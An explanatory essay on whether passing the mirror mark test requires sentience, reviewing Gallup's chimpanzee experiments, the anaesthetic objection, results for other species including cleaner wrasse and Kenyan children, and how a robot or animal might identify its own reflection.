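# Does recognising oneself in a mirror require sentience?

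## What are the mirror and mark tests, and what are they supposed to show?

The mirror test is a family of experiments on how an animal, a child or a machine behaves towards its own reflection. Its strictest common form is the mark test. An experimenter puts a mark on a part of the subject's body that it cannot see directly, such as the forehead, and then provides a mirror. The subject passes if it uses the mirror to respond to the mark on its own body, usually by touching it. Psychologists devised the test around 1970 to study self-recognition in chimpanzees and human infants, and have since tried it on dozens of species. Many people also regard a pass as a sign of consciousness, which raises the question of whether a creature must be able to feel anything in order to pass.

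A chimpanzee wakes from an anaesthetic with red dye on its brow, looks into a mirror and touches the dye. A small humanoid robot with a camera in its head and a coloured sticky note on its face looks into a mirror and lifts its arm towards the note. Must either of them feel anything to do this? Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) programmed such a robot in *Robot in the mirror*, so we can inspect the steps behind its movement, and their account of those steps doesn't mention feeling. A neural network (a program that learns from examples) predicts what the robot's face should look like in the mirror. The system compares this prediction with the camera image, treats the most surprising region as the mark, and converts that region's position into joint angles for the head and arm.

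The reach alone therefore cannot settle whether the chimpanzee feels anything, although many other facts about chimpanzees may bear on that. However, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the robot could already identify itself in the mirror, and they taught it to reach by moving its arm to the right places by hand, so the robot may have skipped the part of the task that matters.

### Gallup's 1970 experiment

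The American psychologist Gordon Gallup reported the first mark test in *Chimpanzees* (1970) and gave a longer account in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). His subjects were two male and two female chimpanzees, born in the wild and not yet adolescent. He kept each animal alone in a small cage, in an otherwise empty room, with a full-length mirror for 10 days. At first the chimpanzees bobbed, vocalised and made threats at the mirror, as they would at another chimpanzee. After the second or third day they began to use the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth, blow bubbles and make faces. Once they did this, they spent less time looking at the mirror.

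Gallup was already convinced that the animals recognised themselves, but he doubted that his descriptions would persuade other researchers. He explained the next stage in an interview for Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, saying that if he saw marks on his own face in a mirror, he would reach up and inspect them. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. He had tried the dye on his own skin some days earlier to check that he could not smell or feel it. After the animals woke, he counted how often they happened to touch the marked places without a mirror, then brought the mirror back and counted again.

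The number of touches rose more than 25-fold. The chimpanzees touched the marked eyebrow over twice as often as the ear, and they looked at their reflections for longer than they had before the marking. Several times an animal examined or smelled the fingers that had touched the dye, although the dye had already dried. Gallup also anaesthetised and marked several comparable chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. These animals did not try to touch the marks and behaved as if facing another chimpanzee. Gallup concluded that the first group had learned to recognise themselves during the 10 days.

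The contrast with the mirror-naive animals is arguably stronger evidence than the 25-fold rise. That figure comes from only four chimpanzees, and they touched the marks so rarely without a mirror that the ratio is calculated from a very small number. The naive animals had the same dye and the same anaesthetic, yet they ignored the marks. This bears on an objection from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argued in 1994 that the chimpanzees were still drowsy during the count without the mirror, and that the later touches were ordinary face-touching that returned as the drug wore off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito replied in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait for a full recovery, sometimes for more than 24 hours. They also cited a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, in which chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear but almost never the unmarked ones. The objection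 looks weak, because ordinary face-touching would not favour the marked side.

Gallup put monkeys of three species (rhesus, stump-tailed and Java macaques) through the same procedure. None used the mirror to explore its own body or investigated the dye. Gallup reported that the monkeys had the mirror for up to 21 consecutive days, while Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, a review of the primate studies, reported 10 days for both monkeys and chimpanzees. Either way, the monkeys had as much time as the chimpanzees needed.

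In the abstract of his 1970 paper, Gallup reported that marked chimpanzees showed evidence of recognising their reflections and that monkeys did not appear to have this capacity. In the body of the paper he went further and claimed the first experimental demonstration of "a self-concept in a subhuman form". He had observed chimpanzees touching the marks and explained this by a self-concept, and most of the later dispute is over that explanation.

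### Controls, and the version for infants

Later researchers tightened the procedure. A dye that people cannot feel may still be noticeable to another species, and some studies use stickers or injected pigment, which have weight or sting. Many experimenters therefore add a colourless or invisible sham mark, applied in the same way. If the subject responds to the coloured mark and ignores the sham, touch or smell alone cannot explain the response. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) noted a limit to this control when discussing an experiment on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, in which the researchers injected pigment under the skin. A colourless injection shows that irritation alone does not produce the behaviour, but the fish may still need to feel the irritation as well as see the mark.

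Another control is for indifference, since an animal might recognise itself but not care about a spot of dye. In 1980 Gallup and two colleagues began to add a mark where the animal can see it without a mirror, such as on the wrist or belly. An animal that inspects its wrist but ignores its forehead is evidently interested in marks, so indifference cannot explain why it failed the test.

De Waal would also exclude any subject that was trained for the task or that still reacts to its reflection as if it were another animal. He counts only the subject's untrained response to the first mark it discovers with the help of a mirror.

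Developmental psychologists have their own version of the test for human infants, which Amsterdam (1972) used in *Mirror self-image reactions before age two*. According to Bard, Todd and colleagues in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, she and Gallup worked independently. The mother covertly puts a spot of rouge beside the child's nose, so no anaesthetic is needed. Amsterdam's criteria for recognition were also broader than Gallup's. She counted touching the rouge, but also turning the head to observe the nose, pointing to oneself, or naming oneself aloud.

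Towards the end of the first year, infants mostly smile and vocalise at the reflection, and in the second year some become coy or avoid it. Gallup and colleagues reported that some children use the mirror to investigate the mark from around 18 months and that most do so by age two. Anderson and Gallup placed the change at about 16 to 24 months. These ages may not hold everywhere. When Tanya Broesch and colleagues revisited Amsterdam's work across several cultures in 2010, most Canadian and American children responded to the mark, but markedly fewer children at non-Western rural sites did.

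The terms "dot test", "spot test", "rouge test" and "mark test" usually refer to the same procedure, whatever the mark is made of and wherever the experimenter puts it. Heyes (1995) criticised the usual interpretation but described the core of the procedure much as supporters of that interpretation do: the subject can detect the mark only by sight, and the experimenter compares touches to the marked area without a mirror and then with one.

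"Mirror test" is a looser term than "mark test", and some mirror-test results are much weaker evidence of self-recognition. In 1995 Marc Hauser and colleagues reported that cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, looked at the mirror for longer after the researchers changed the colour of their hair tufts. Gallup and colleagues pointed out that a tamarin would also stare if it took the reflection for another monkey with bright purple hair, and Hauser's group later failed to repeat the finding. An animal that can tell its reflection from a stranger also doesn't necessarily recognise itself. De Waal found that female capuchin monkeys made about 38 times more eye contact with their mirror image than with an unfamiliar monkey. He took this to mean that capuchins realise the image is not a stranger.

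### Self-recognition, self-awareness and sentience

Self-recognition here means taking an image to be an image of oneself. It is narrower than self-awareness, which covers at least two capacities. One is bodily self-awareness, the representation of one's own body as one's own. De Waal gave the example of a monkey that has to know whether a branch will carry its weight before it lands there. Monkeys do this constantly but still fail the mark test, so a creature can keep track of its own body without recognising that body in a mirror.

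Psychological self-awareness means representing one's mental states as one's own, as when a person notices that she is unsure of an answer. It too can exist without mirror self-recognition. Gallup cited reports of people born with defective vision who gained normal sight through surgery and at first reacted to a mirror as if they had met somebody else. Presumably they could reflect on their thoughts as well as anyone, but they had never learned what a mirror does.

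Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure, that feel like something to the one who has them. A ten-month-old baby who bumps her head is in pain, on any ordinary view, even though she may still greet her own reflection as a playmate. Gallup drew a related distinction between having an experience and being aware of having it. Sentience requires only the experience, while awareness of it is part of psychological self-awareness. An animal could therefore be in pain without ever representing to itself that it is in pain.

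These distinctions matter because common definitions of self-awareness don't make them. Gallup and colleagues described self-awareness in its most rudimentary form as the ability to become the object of your own attention. A chimpanzee that touches a mark on its brow while looking in a mirror meets that description with respect to its body, but the touch doesn't show whether it can also attend to its own beliefs or pains.

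Processing is mechanical if an engineer could specify and build every step of it without assuming that anything is felt. A thermostat works this way, and it does not recognise anything, including itself. The robot's comparison of a predicted face with the face it sees is also mechanical. This definition does not rule out that a mechanical process could be felt. Every step in a chimpanzee's nervous system might turn out to be mechanical, and that would not make the chimpanzee any less able to suffer.

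### Two steps within a pass

Passing the test involves at least two steps. In the detection step, the subject classifies the image as an image of itself. In the inference step, it uses the image to learn something new about itself, such as "there is a mark on my forehead". A woman who sees herself in a shop window may recognise herself at once but not notice the ink on her cheek, so she completes only the detection step. Someone who hears from a friend that he has ink on his cheek learns the new fact without detecting himself in any image.

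The criteria for passing measure different steps. A toddler who says her own name in front of the mirror has given evidence that she detects herself in it, but she may not have noticed the rouge. Touching the mark looks like evidence of both steps, but a subject could touch it without detecting itself. Hoffmann and colleagues described a subject that takes the reflection for another individual with a mark on its forehead and then checks its own forehead as well. They held that this response should not count as a pass and that experimenters need to control for it.

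The two steps may also require different abilities. Telling that an image is one's own could take only fairly simple matching, for instance of one's own movements with those in the mirror. Some would argue that drawing a conclusion about oneself, as oneself, takes something more, and if any part of the test requires sentience, the inference step is more likely to.

### Two claims about sentience

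Chelsea Wald wrote in Nautilus (*When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness?*, 2014) that people often take passing the test as proof of animal consciousness, though this interpretation has always been controversial. Such discussions tend to conflate two claims that differ in their logic and in the evidence that would count against them.

One claim is that sentience is needed to pass. If so, every creature or machine that passes can feel, while those that fail may or may not. A single subject that passed without feeling anything would refute this claim. The other claim is that passing is needed for sentience. This would mean that every creature that fails feels nothing, but some unfeeling things might still pass. Finding one feeling creature that failed would refute it.

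Human infants seem to provide that refutation. Babies under a year old do not pass, yet hardly anyone now doubts that they can feel pain. The same goes for adults who see a stranger in the mirror when they first gain their sight. Anyone who infers from a monkey's failure that it has no feelings would have to explain why the inference does not apply to babies.

The claim that sentience is needed to pass is harder to test. The obvious candidates for a counterexample are machines, but a defender of the claim can argue that a machine did not really pass, because its builders supplied the detection step or taught it the response. The defender can also argue that the machine passed and did feel something, which we cannot check because there is no independent measure of feeling in machines. It is easier to determine whether an explanation of a pass has to mention feeling at any step. Even if it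 does not, passing could still be useful evidence of sentience in animals, provided that those that pass also tend to feel. That evidence would depend on how animals happen to have evolved, so it would not apply to a robot.

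## Who passes the mark test, and how reliable are the results?

Most chimpanzees tested have failed the mark test. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) compares pass rates from earlier experiments with results for the cleaner wrasse.

| Species | Number tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | about 40% |
| Gorilla | 15 | about 30% |
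| Orangutan | 6 | about 50% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 4 |
| Magpie | 5 | 2 |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 17 |

The figures give only a rough ranking. Most samples are tiny. One pass among three elephants, for example, is statistically compatible with a true pass rate from about 1% to 90%. Researchers also count different behaviour as a pass in different species, because a dolphin cannot touch its own face and a fish has no hands. Kohda and colleagues listed clearly negative results for gibbons, monkeys, pigs, dogs, cats, pandas, parrots and some crows. These results all come from animals without special training. The monkeys and pigeons that passed after training raise separate questions.

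### Chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos

The evidence is broadest for chimpanzees. Anderson and Gallup described passes reported by several research groups and found that recognition usually lasts. Eight years after a first assessment, 67% of 12 chimpanzees reacted to the mirror as they had before. Six females that passed with a flat mirror also inspected themselves the first time they saw convex, concave and three-panelled mirrors. Upbringing seems to matter, since chimpanzees that grew up in isolation in a laboratory showed no sign of self-recognition, while wild-born animals raised in groups did.

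The effect of age is less clear. In 1993 Povinelli and colleagues tested 92 chimpanzees and found signs of self-recognition in only one of the 46 animals aged two to six. The signs were most common between the ages of eight and 15. But these signs included picking at the face in front of a mirror as well as touching a mark. Heyes looked only at the mark tests, which covered 38 animals, and found no reliable increase with age. If anything, the younger chimpanzees did slightly better.

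A few orangutans have passed the mark test. Lethmate and Dücker reported in 1973 that two zoo orangutans used a mirror to investigate marks they could not otherwise see, and Suarez and Gallup reported another pass in 1981. Heyes objected that the animals in the 1973 study could have felt the marks or noticed the experimenters applying them. Bonobos pick at their noses and eyes in front of mirrors, but the bonobo studies that Anderson and Gallup reviewed did not include mark tests.

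### Could the anaesthetic explain the chimpanzees' touches?

Heyes's explanation, that the chimpanzees touched their faces more as the anaesthetic wore off, would also account for the monkeys' failures. In 1984 Dimond and Harries counted about six face touches per five minutes in chimpanzees and 0.3 in monkeys. At those rates, a fully awake chimpanzee would touch a mark by accident more often than a monkey would. Suarez and Gallup replied that they had counted about four touches per five minutes in monkeys, and argued that the species hardly differ. Heyes pointed out that they had compared their own monkeys with another group's chimpanzees, under different conditions. When Gallup's group later counted face touches in chimpanzees, they found nearly 12 per five minutes.

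She also argued that the effect is smaller than Gallup's group totals suggest. In one experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks 2.5 times on average in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In a study by Swartz and Evans, 11 chimpanzees averaged 3.3 touches without the mirror and 2.9 with it, and only one touched its marks more with the mirror.

These averages are weaker evidence against self-recognition than they seem. If only some chimpanzees recognise themselves, an average combines many animals that do nothing with a few that respond strongly. The spread in Povinelli's data fits such a mixture, with a standard deviation of 8.0 touches around a mean of 3.9, but it could also come from differences in how quickly the animals wake up.

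One way to test the drug explanation is to mark animals without using the drug. In 1986 Robert marked a chimpanzee and an orangutan while they slept naturally, and neither touched the marks more with a mirror than without. Heyes noted that her hypothesis predicts this result. Gallup and his colleagues replied that both animals were too young to pass. Heyes fairly answered that the mark-test data show no clear effect of age, but two animals are too few to settle the matter when most chimpanzees fail anyway. Human infants pass without anaesthetic, so the drug cannot explain passes in general.

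The more decisive control compares marked with unmarked parts of the same face. Heyes proposed marking one eyebrow and the opposite ear, then counting touches to those places and to the unmarked eyebrow and ear, first without a mirror and then with one. An animal that uses the mirror should touch the marked places more than the unmarked ones, but only when the mirror is present. Nobody should be in the room, in case the animal picks up cues from them, and ideally whoever scores the video should not know where the marks are.

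Gallup and colleagues had already filmed one chimpanzee, Megan, who touched her marked eye and ear more than the unmarked ones. Heyes replied that Megan might have had an itch or a habit of touching one side. In *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* (1997), Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues reported new data that they said falsified the central predictions of Heyes's account. A fading anaesthetic does not easily explain why their chimpanzees preferred to touch the marked brow and ear, but an itch under the dye could, so it is still necessary to count touches without a mirror. With both the unmarked side and the count without a mirror as controls, the anaesthetic is no longer a good explanation, although the 1997 team included Gallup, so it was not independent of the original claim.

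### Elephants, dolphins, magpies, mice and ants

Outside the apes, the evidence usually comes from a few individual animals. In 1989 Povinelli found no self-recognition in Asian elephants, although they could use a mirror to find hidden food. Joshua Plotnik and Diana Reiss tested three more in 2006, using a very large mirror and a sham mark as a control. One of the three touched the visible mark on her head.

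Dolphins have no hand or trunk to touch a mark with, so researchers have measured how long a dolphin holds its body so that the mirror shows the marked place, and compared this with its behaviour after a sham mark. This measure is reasonable but weaker than a touch, because a dolphin might turn its marked flank towards the mirror after noticing something interesting on the side of what it takes to be another dolphin.

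In a 2008 experiment by Helmut Prior and colleagues, two of five magpies tried to remove a coloured sticker from their throats. The sham was a black sticker, which was hard to see against their black feathers. Manuel Soler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition, so the original result is in some doubt.

Takashi Kitamura's laboratory in Texas reported in the journal Neuron in 2023 that black mice with white ink on their foreheads groomed their heads more in front of a mirror. They did so only if they were used to mirrors, had lived with other black mice, and had a large spot of ink. Black ink did not produce the effect. The researchers thought the mice needed to feel the ink as well as see it, which makes this a weaker pass than a chimpanzee's.

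In 2015 Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported that ants in front of a mirror tried to clean a blue dot from their heads but ignored a brown dot that matched their own colour. No independent laboratory appears to have replicated this finding, and it should not count as a pass until one does.

### The first cleaner wrasse experiment

The cleaner wrasse eats parasites from the skin of larger "client" fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, chose the species because it is good at seeing small spots on skin and has a reason to act on them. It cannot touch its own throat, but many fish scrape their bodies against rock or sand to remove parasites. The team treated scraping as equivalent to touching.

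Kohda and colleagues gave ten wild-caught wrasses a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection at first but had stopped by day seven. Around days three to five, these seven did odd things in front of the mirror, such as approaching it upside down, about 36 times an hour. They did not do this when alone, and other wrasses did not do it towards a real fish behind glass. The researchers compared this behaviour to the way chimpanzees seem to check whether the reflection moves with them.

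After two weeks the team anaesthetised the fish at night and injected a spot of brown gel, about the size of a parasite, under the skin. Four fish received it on the throat, where they could see it only in the mirror. Three of the four then scraped their throats, 37 times in total. None of them did so before the marking, with a transparent sham mark, or with the brown mark while a sheet covered the mirror. The researchers marked another four fish on the head but did not count their scraping, because some had also scraped their faces before the brown mark.

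The journal published the paper with a note that expert reviewers had disagreed about it. Four fish is a small sample, and de Waal and others suspected that the fish could feel the injection. The mark was also coloured like a parasite, so an inborn reaction to parasites might explain the scraping without any self-recognition.

Kohda and colleagues anticipated the objection about parasites. A cleaner wrasse normally bites parasites off its clients, so a simple reflex should have made it bite the mirror. The researchers also put identical marks on the glass, and the fish neither bit at them nor scraped themselves. This answers one version of the objection well, but a fish that sees a parasite on a companion might scrape its own skin by reflex, much as people may start to scratch when they see somebody else with lice.

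Researchers also disagreed about whether scraping is self-directed. Kohda and colleagues answered that other researchers had accepted it as self-directed in dolphins, and that it would be arbitrary to reject it in fish. They had also marked wrasses on the side of the body, where the fish could see the spot directly, and these fish scraped that spot more. Fish can evidently aim their scraping at a mark, but this alone doesn't show that they used the mirror to work out where to scrape.

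### The larger study of 2022

The 2022 study tested new fish to address these objections. In a repeat of the original test, all eight wrasses scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, about 2.3 times an hour. None did so without a mark, with a sham mark, or with a brown mark but no mirror. With the brown mark and the mirror, they also spent about 74 seconds in every ten minutes in an upright position that let them see their throats, up from about 25. Six more fish gave the same result, bringing the total to the 14 out of 14 that Kohda and colleagues reported.

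Heyes's worry about anaesthetic applies here too, because these fish had been under anaesthetic the night before and were always tested with the covered mirror first. However, they scraped the rest of their bodies about 3.5 to 3.8 times an hour in all four conditions. If they had simply been becoming more active, that rate should have risen too.

The second group of six also received green and blue marks before the brown one. None of them scraped at the green or blue marks, and they did not spend extra time showing those marks to the mirror. The injection was the same each time, so a faint sensation together with a visible spot is not enough to cause scraping. The spot apparently has to look like a parasite. This weakens the claim that the fish merely felt the mark, but it strengthens the suspicion that the behaviour is specific to parasites, whereas a chimpanzee will investigate a red spot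 that resembles nothing in particular.

The researchers injected six other fish with the gel about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm. These fish scraped their throats about as often with a mirror as without one. So real irritation causes scraping even without a mirror, and the shallow mark probably doesn't irritate. It might still cause a sensation too weak to prompt scraping until the fish also sees a parasite in the right place. Kohda and colleagues accepted that injecting the mark may be a shortcoming, but they saw no way to paint one on a fish.

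The most informative control used six fish that had already passed the mark test. Each had a brown mark on its throat and could see, through clear glass, a neighbour with the same mark. None scraped its throat in two hours. This counts strongly against the idea that fish scrape by reflex when they see a parasite on any companion. The fish responded to their mirror image but not to a similar fish beside them, so they must have been able to tell the two apart.

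Kohda and colleagues also moved the mirror to the other end of the tank. Rhesus monkeys that are used to a mirror may threaten their reflection again when the mirror is moved, but six wrasses did not. The researchers conceded that a fish used to one particular neighbour would also stay calm wherever it met that neighbour.

Five of nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror scraped their throats within two hours, although Gallup's mirror-naive chimpanzees had ignored their marks and naive fish should presumably do the same. The nine fish averaged 0.44 scrapes an hour, compared with 2.36 for experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues said that these data could support either side. They noted that Gallup had watched his naive animals for only 30 minutes, so nobody knows what a chimpanzee would do in two hours.

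### How quickly do the fish respond?

Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, investigated this awkward result in a new experiment. They put a brown mark on the throats of nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, uncovered the mirror the next morning, and filmed the fish for eight hours a day over five days. A fish's first throat scrape would show when it began to recognise itself.

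Seven of the nine fish began by attacking their reflections, typically for eight or nine minutes, and then mostly kept to the far end of the tank. All nine later approached the mirror, lined themselves up with their reflections and appeared to watch them. The researchers interpreted this as a test of whether the image moved with the fish. Six fish scraped their throats within two hours, the fastest after about 30 minutes, and a seventh did so later. The first six began scraping only after their last checking movements, with a median gap of about ten minutes.

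After their first scrape, the fish touched the mirror more gently, beat their tails less and swam more slowly. On later days, three of them picked up bits of shrimp, dropped them near the mirror and followed them down while touching the glass. Sogawa and colleagues took this as exploration of how mirrors work. They argued that the fish recognised themselves too quickly to have learned it by association, and must have had a sense of self before they saw a mirror.

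The timing is interesting, but the argument depends on treating the first scrape as the moment of self-recognition, which critics dispute. Calmer behaviour afterwards might also mean that the fish had got used to an apparent rival. The researchers did not measure how fast a wrasse can learn an association. The study also had fewer controls than the earlier ones. It had no sham-marked group, and the team filmed the marked fish for only 20 minutes before uncovering the mirror. Repeating the 2022 test with a marked neighbour would be especially useful for fish new to mirrors, because the original used only fish that already knew them. If a wrasse new to mirrors scraped at the sight of a marked stranger, that would undermine the claim of rapid self-recognition.

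All three studies also come from one laboratory in Osaka. Gallup and Anderson have asked that a species pass repeatedly, ideally in different laboratories, before it counts as recognising itself. New students ran the 2022 replication, which gives some protection against one person's mistakes. But two of them counted the throat scrapes from video, and the head of the project checked their counts. They reported blind scoring only for how the fish watched the mirror before being marked. A replication in another laboratory, with scorers who did not know which fish had which mark, would add more evidence than testing another dozen fish in Osaka.

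Even so, the wrasse's response to its own reflection seems fairly reliable. All 14 fish passed, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the controls rule out most of the simpler explanations that critics proposed in 2019. It is less certain that the fish would use the mirror for anything other than a parasite. The same group has since tested wrasses with photographs of their own faces, which bears on how they identify the image.

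### Failures that may have other causes

The wrasse results also show how easily the test can give a false negative. None of the six fish passed with blue and green marks, but the same six all passed when the mark was brown. A researcher who had used only blue gel would have concluded that the species fails. A failure is informative only if the animal notices the mark, cares about it, can do something about it and is willing to look in the mirror.

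Elephants that ignore the mark may not care about it. In *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests May Still Have Sense of Self*, Plotnik told Scientific American that primates groom things off their bodies, whereas elephants put mud and dirt on. The two elephants that ignored the mark in his study still made repetitive movements at the mirror, as if checking the connection between the image and themselves. Dogs rely heavily on smell, so a coloured spot on the forehead may mean little to them even if they see it.

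Some animals have no obvious way to respond to a mark. Manta rays behave unusually in front of mirrors, and some researchers have suggested that they recognise themselves. Nobody had given them a mark test when Kohda and colleagues wrote in 2019, and it is hard to say what would count as passing. If researchers decide which movement counts only after watching the animal, they can easily mistake an unrelated movement for a pass.

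Gorillas are the most thoroughly studied case. Eye contact is often a threat among gorillas, so a gorilla might avoid its reflection and never learn whose it is. In 1999 Shillito and colleagues tested this idea with angled mirrors that prevented two gorillas from meeting their own gaze. After 33 days with the mirrors, for about 45 minutes a day, both gorillas still ignored the mark on their heads, although they were very interested in marks on their wrists. Neither avoidance of eye contact nor indifference to marks can fully explain why they ignored the head mark.

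Some gorillas seem to pass the mark test. Anderson and Gallup reported that Koko, who had learned sign language, almost never touched the target area of her head in sham sessions but touched it almost 50 times when she had a real mark and a mirror. A zoo gorilla called Xebo also touched his mark significantly more with a mirror than without. The psychologist Robert Mitchell told Scientific American that gorillas sometimes left the mirror and wiped the mark off in a corner, where a standard count would not include it. Anderson and Gallup concluded that some gorillas may be able to recognise themselves, although the evidence is weaker than for chimpanzees. Gorillas that grow up in close contact with people may be more likely to show this ability.

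Sogawa and colleagues go much further, suggesting that pigs, rhesus monkeys, manta rays and several birds probably recognise themselves and fail only because the test does not suit them. That is possible for some of these species, but it is a poor explanation for rhesus monkeys, which inspected the marks they could see directly and ignored those on their faces.

### Children who do not touch the mark

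About 65% of human infants touch the mark by 18 months, according to a figure Kohda and colleagues cited in 2019, but the usual timetable is based mostly on studies of Western children. When Broesch and her colleagues gave the test to 82 children in Kenya, some as old as six, only two passed. Heidi Keller had already reported in 2004 that children in some non-Western communities passed later, and she expected them all to pass eventually. Broesch's results suggest that some may never touch the mark.

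The Kenyan children were healthy and showed no lack of empathy. Most of them stood still in front of the mirror and looked uncomfortable, without smiling at the reflection or greeting it as they might another child. Scientific American reported Broesch's view that this "freezing" is indirect evidence that they recognised themselves. Mitchell suggested that an unexpected mark stuns children who learn from their first games to be part of a group, because they are not supposed to look different. Many Western parents, by contrast, point at mirrors and ask "Who's that?", which is close to practice for the test.

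Anderson and Gallup cited a comparison of toddlers in four cultural settings that supports the same interpretation. The differences in the children's responses largely followed how much their caretakers emphasised individuality and autonomy. Freezing alone is ambiguous, since a child may also stand still because a strange adult is watching her. But it is far more likely that these children were reluctant to touch the mark than that Kenyan six-year-olds cannot recognise themselves. If an animal species scored two out of 82, researchers would almost certainly report that it had failed the test.

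## How can a creature or machine tell that an image is of itself?

A child who freezes in front of a mirror may recognise her own face, but her behaviour doesn't show how she recognises it. Children aren't born knowing what their faces look like. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, found many theories of how infants come to recognise information about themselves, but no complete answer.

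A creature or machine could identify its mirror image in at least three ways. It can check whether the image moves when it moves (contingency matching), whether the body in the image is positioned the way its own body feels (kinesthetic-visual matching), or whether the image looks the way it remembers itself looking. These methods use different information, so they should give different results if an experimenter replaces the mirror with something else.

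| Method | What the subject needs | Recognises its own photograph? | Recognises a delayed video of itself? | Mistakes a copying stranger for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency matching | A record of its own movements and a view of the image's movements | No | Only if it allows for the delay | Yes, if the copying is fast and accurate |
| Kinesthetic-visual matching | The felt position of its body and a way to turn this into a visual outline | Only if the pose happens to match | Only while it holds the same pose | Yes, if the stranger has a similar shape |
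| Remembered appearance | A stored image of its own face or body | Yes | Yes | Only if the stranger looks like it |

A real animal may combine the methods, or use one to learn another.

### Contingency matching

Suppose a robot moves its arm left or right at random ten times, and each time notes whether the arm in the image moved the same way. If the image is of the robot, the movements match with probability 0.9, because the camera sometimes records a movement incorrectly. If the image is of something else that moves independently, they match with probability 0.5. A match is therefore 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the image is of the robot as if it is of something else, and a mismatch is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely.

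Nine matches and one mismatch multiply the odds by 1.8 to the ninth power times 0.2, which is about 40. If the robot started with odds of 1 to 9 that the image was of itself, the odds rise to about 4.4 to 1, or a probability of 82%. With only five matches out of ten, they would have fallen to about 1 to 1,500. This calculation treats the ten moments as independent. A stranger who happens to wave in time with the robot will probably continue for a while, so ten moments in quick succession are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

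The calculation needs only a list of commands and a list of observed movements, so it doesn't require feeling. A spreadsheet could do the multiplication. In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) gave a robot a more elaborate version, which adds up evidence that the robot's own actions are producing what it sees. An animal might compare the image with movements that it consciously feels, but the method works equally well with a record of movements that involves no feeling.

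The example also shows how the method can go wrong. A photograph stays still whatever the robot does, so it counts as a mismatch every time. With a video delayed by a few seconds, the robot compares each command with the result of an earlier one, so the two match only by chance. It could try several delays, but each extra delay it tries makes an accidental match more likely.

A good mimic is harder to rule out. If a stranger copies 80% of the robot's movements, a match is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from a reflection as from the mimic, and a mismatch is half as likely. Nine matches out of ten then multiply the odds that the image is a reflection by only 1.4. A robot that had not considered mimics would still multiply them by 40 and mistake the stranger for itself. But a human mimic needs a fraction of a second to react, so a subject with precise timing might notice the lag.

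Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that contingency matching, unlike comparing appearances, avoids the problem of matching images that differ in size, angle or clothing. They cited an experiment in which Bigelow showed children moving images made from photographs of themselves or of other infants. The images moved either in step with the child or out of step. The children used movement as a cue to whether an image was of them.

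An unpublished thesis, *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition*, also suggests that exact appearance matters little to young children. The researcher filmed 77 infants aged one to 24 months in front of mirrors with four levels of distortion, and the infants responded in the same way to plain and distorted images. A distorted image changes how a child looks but still moves when she does. The evidence is weak because most of the infants were too young to recognise themselves in any mirror.

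Bahrick and Watson found in 1985 that five-month-olds can detect contingency, meaning they notice whether the movement they see matches the movement they feel. Babies of that age still fail the mark test. Mitchell cited this result against Heyes's suggestion that monkeys might fail because they don't notice that the reflection moves with them. Heyes replied that an animal needs to detect contingency to inspect its body in a mirror, but that she had never claimed this was enough. She added that babies and monkeys may fail for different reasons.

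Heyes is right that contingency is not enough, because people and animals control many things that aren't themselves. A monkey steering a cursor with a joystick sees the cursor move whenever she moves her hand, and the robot's calculation would raise the odds 40-fold for the cursor, as it does for a reflection. The calculation supports only "I control this". The robot can conclude "this is me" only if it already assumes that the image shows somebody's body. Its designer could build in that assumption, but a baby or a monkey must get it some other way.

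### Mitchell's two theories

Hoffmann and colleagues describe two theories that Mitchell proposed in 1993 of how an animal recognises itself in a mirror. In the "inductive" theory, the animal must be able to use the felt position of its body to picture how such a body would look, an ability called kinesthetic-visual matching. It must also understand that mirrors give accurate images that change along with the things in front of them. The animal can then notice that the body in the mirror has the shape and posture it feels itself to have, and infer that the image is of its own body. Mitchell thought that such an animal would probably pass the mark test.

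This theory connects self-recognition with imitation, because an imitator also has to relate a posture it sees to one it feels. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle notes in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that the internal picture may be little more than a silhouette, without colour or fur. The theory therefore predicts that a subject relying on this picture alone could not distinguish itself from a stranger of the same build in the same pose. Hoffmann and colleagues found it unclear whether Mitchell meant a match between two postures or between two movements, but thought he emphasised posture more. If he meant movement, his theory is closer to contingency matching, though it still requires a picture of a body, while the robot needed only a list of commands.

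This method uses information about where the parts of the body are, which a robot can get from sensors in its joints. An engineer could build the whole comparison without assuming that the robot feels its arm, even though the word "felt" may suggest that the method requires sentience.

In Mitchell's "deductive" theory, the animal relies more on reasoning. It has to understand that objects, including its own body, continue to exist when it can't see them. It has to understand mirrors, as in the inductive theory. It also has to recognise a body part as part of a body even when it sees the part separately, and see that its own hand is similar to another animal's. Such an animal could look at its hand in the mirror and reason that, because the hand is attached to its body and mirrors are accurate, a mirror showing its hand must also be showing its body. Mitchell held that these abilities are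 necessary and sufficient for self-recognition.

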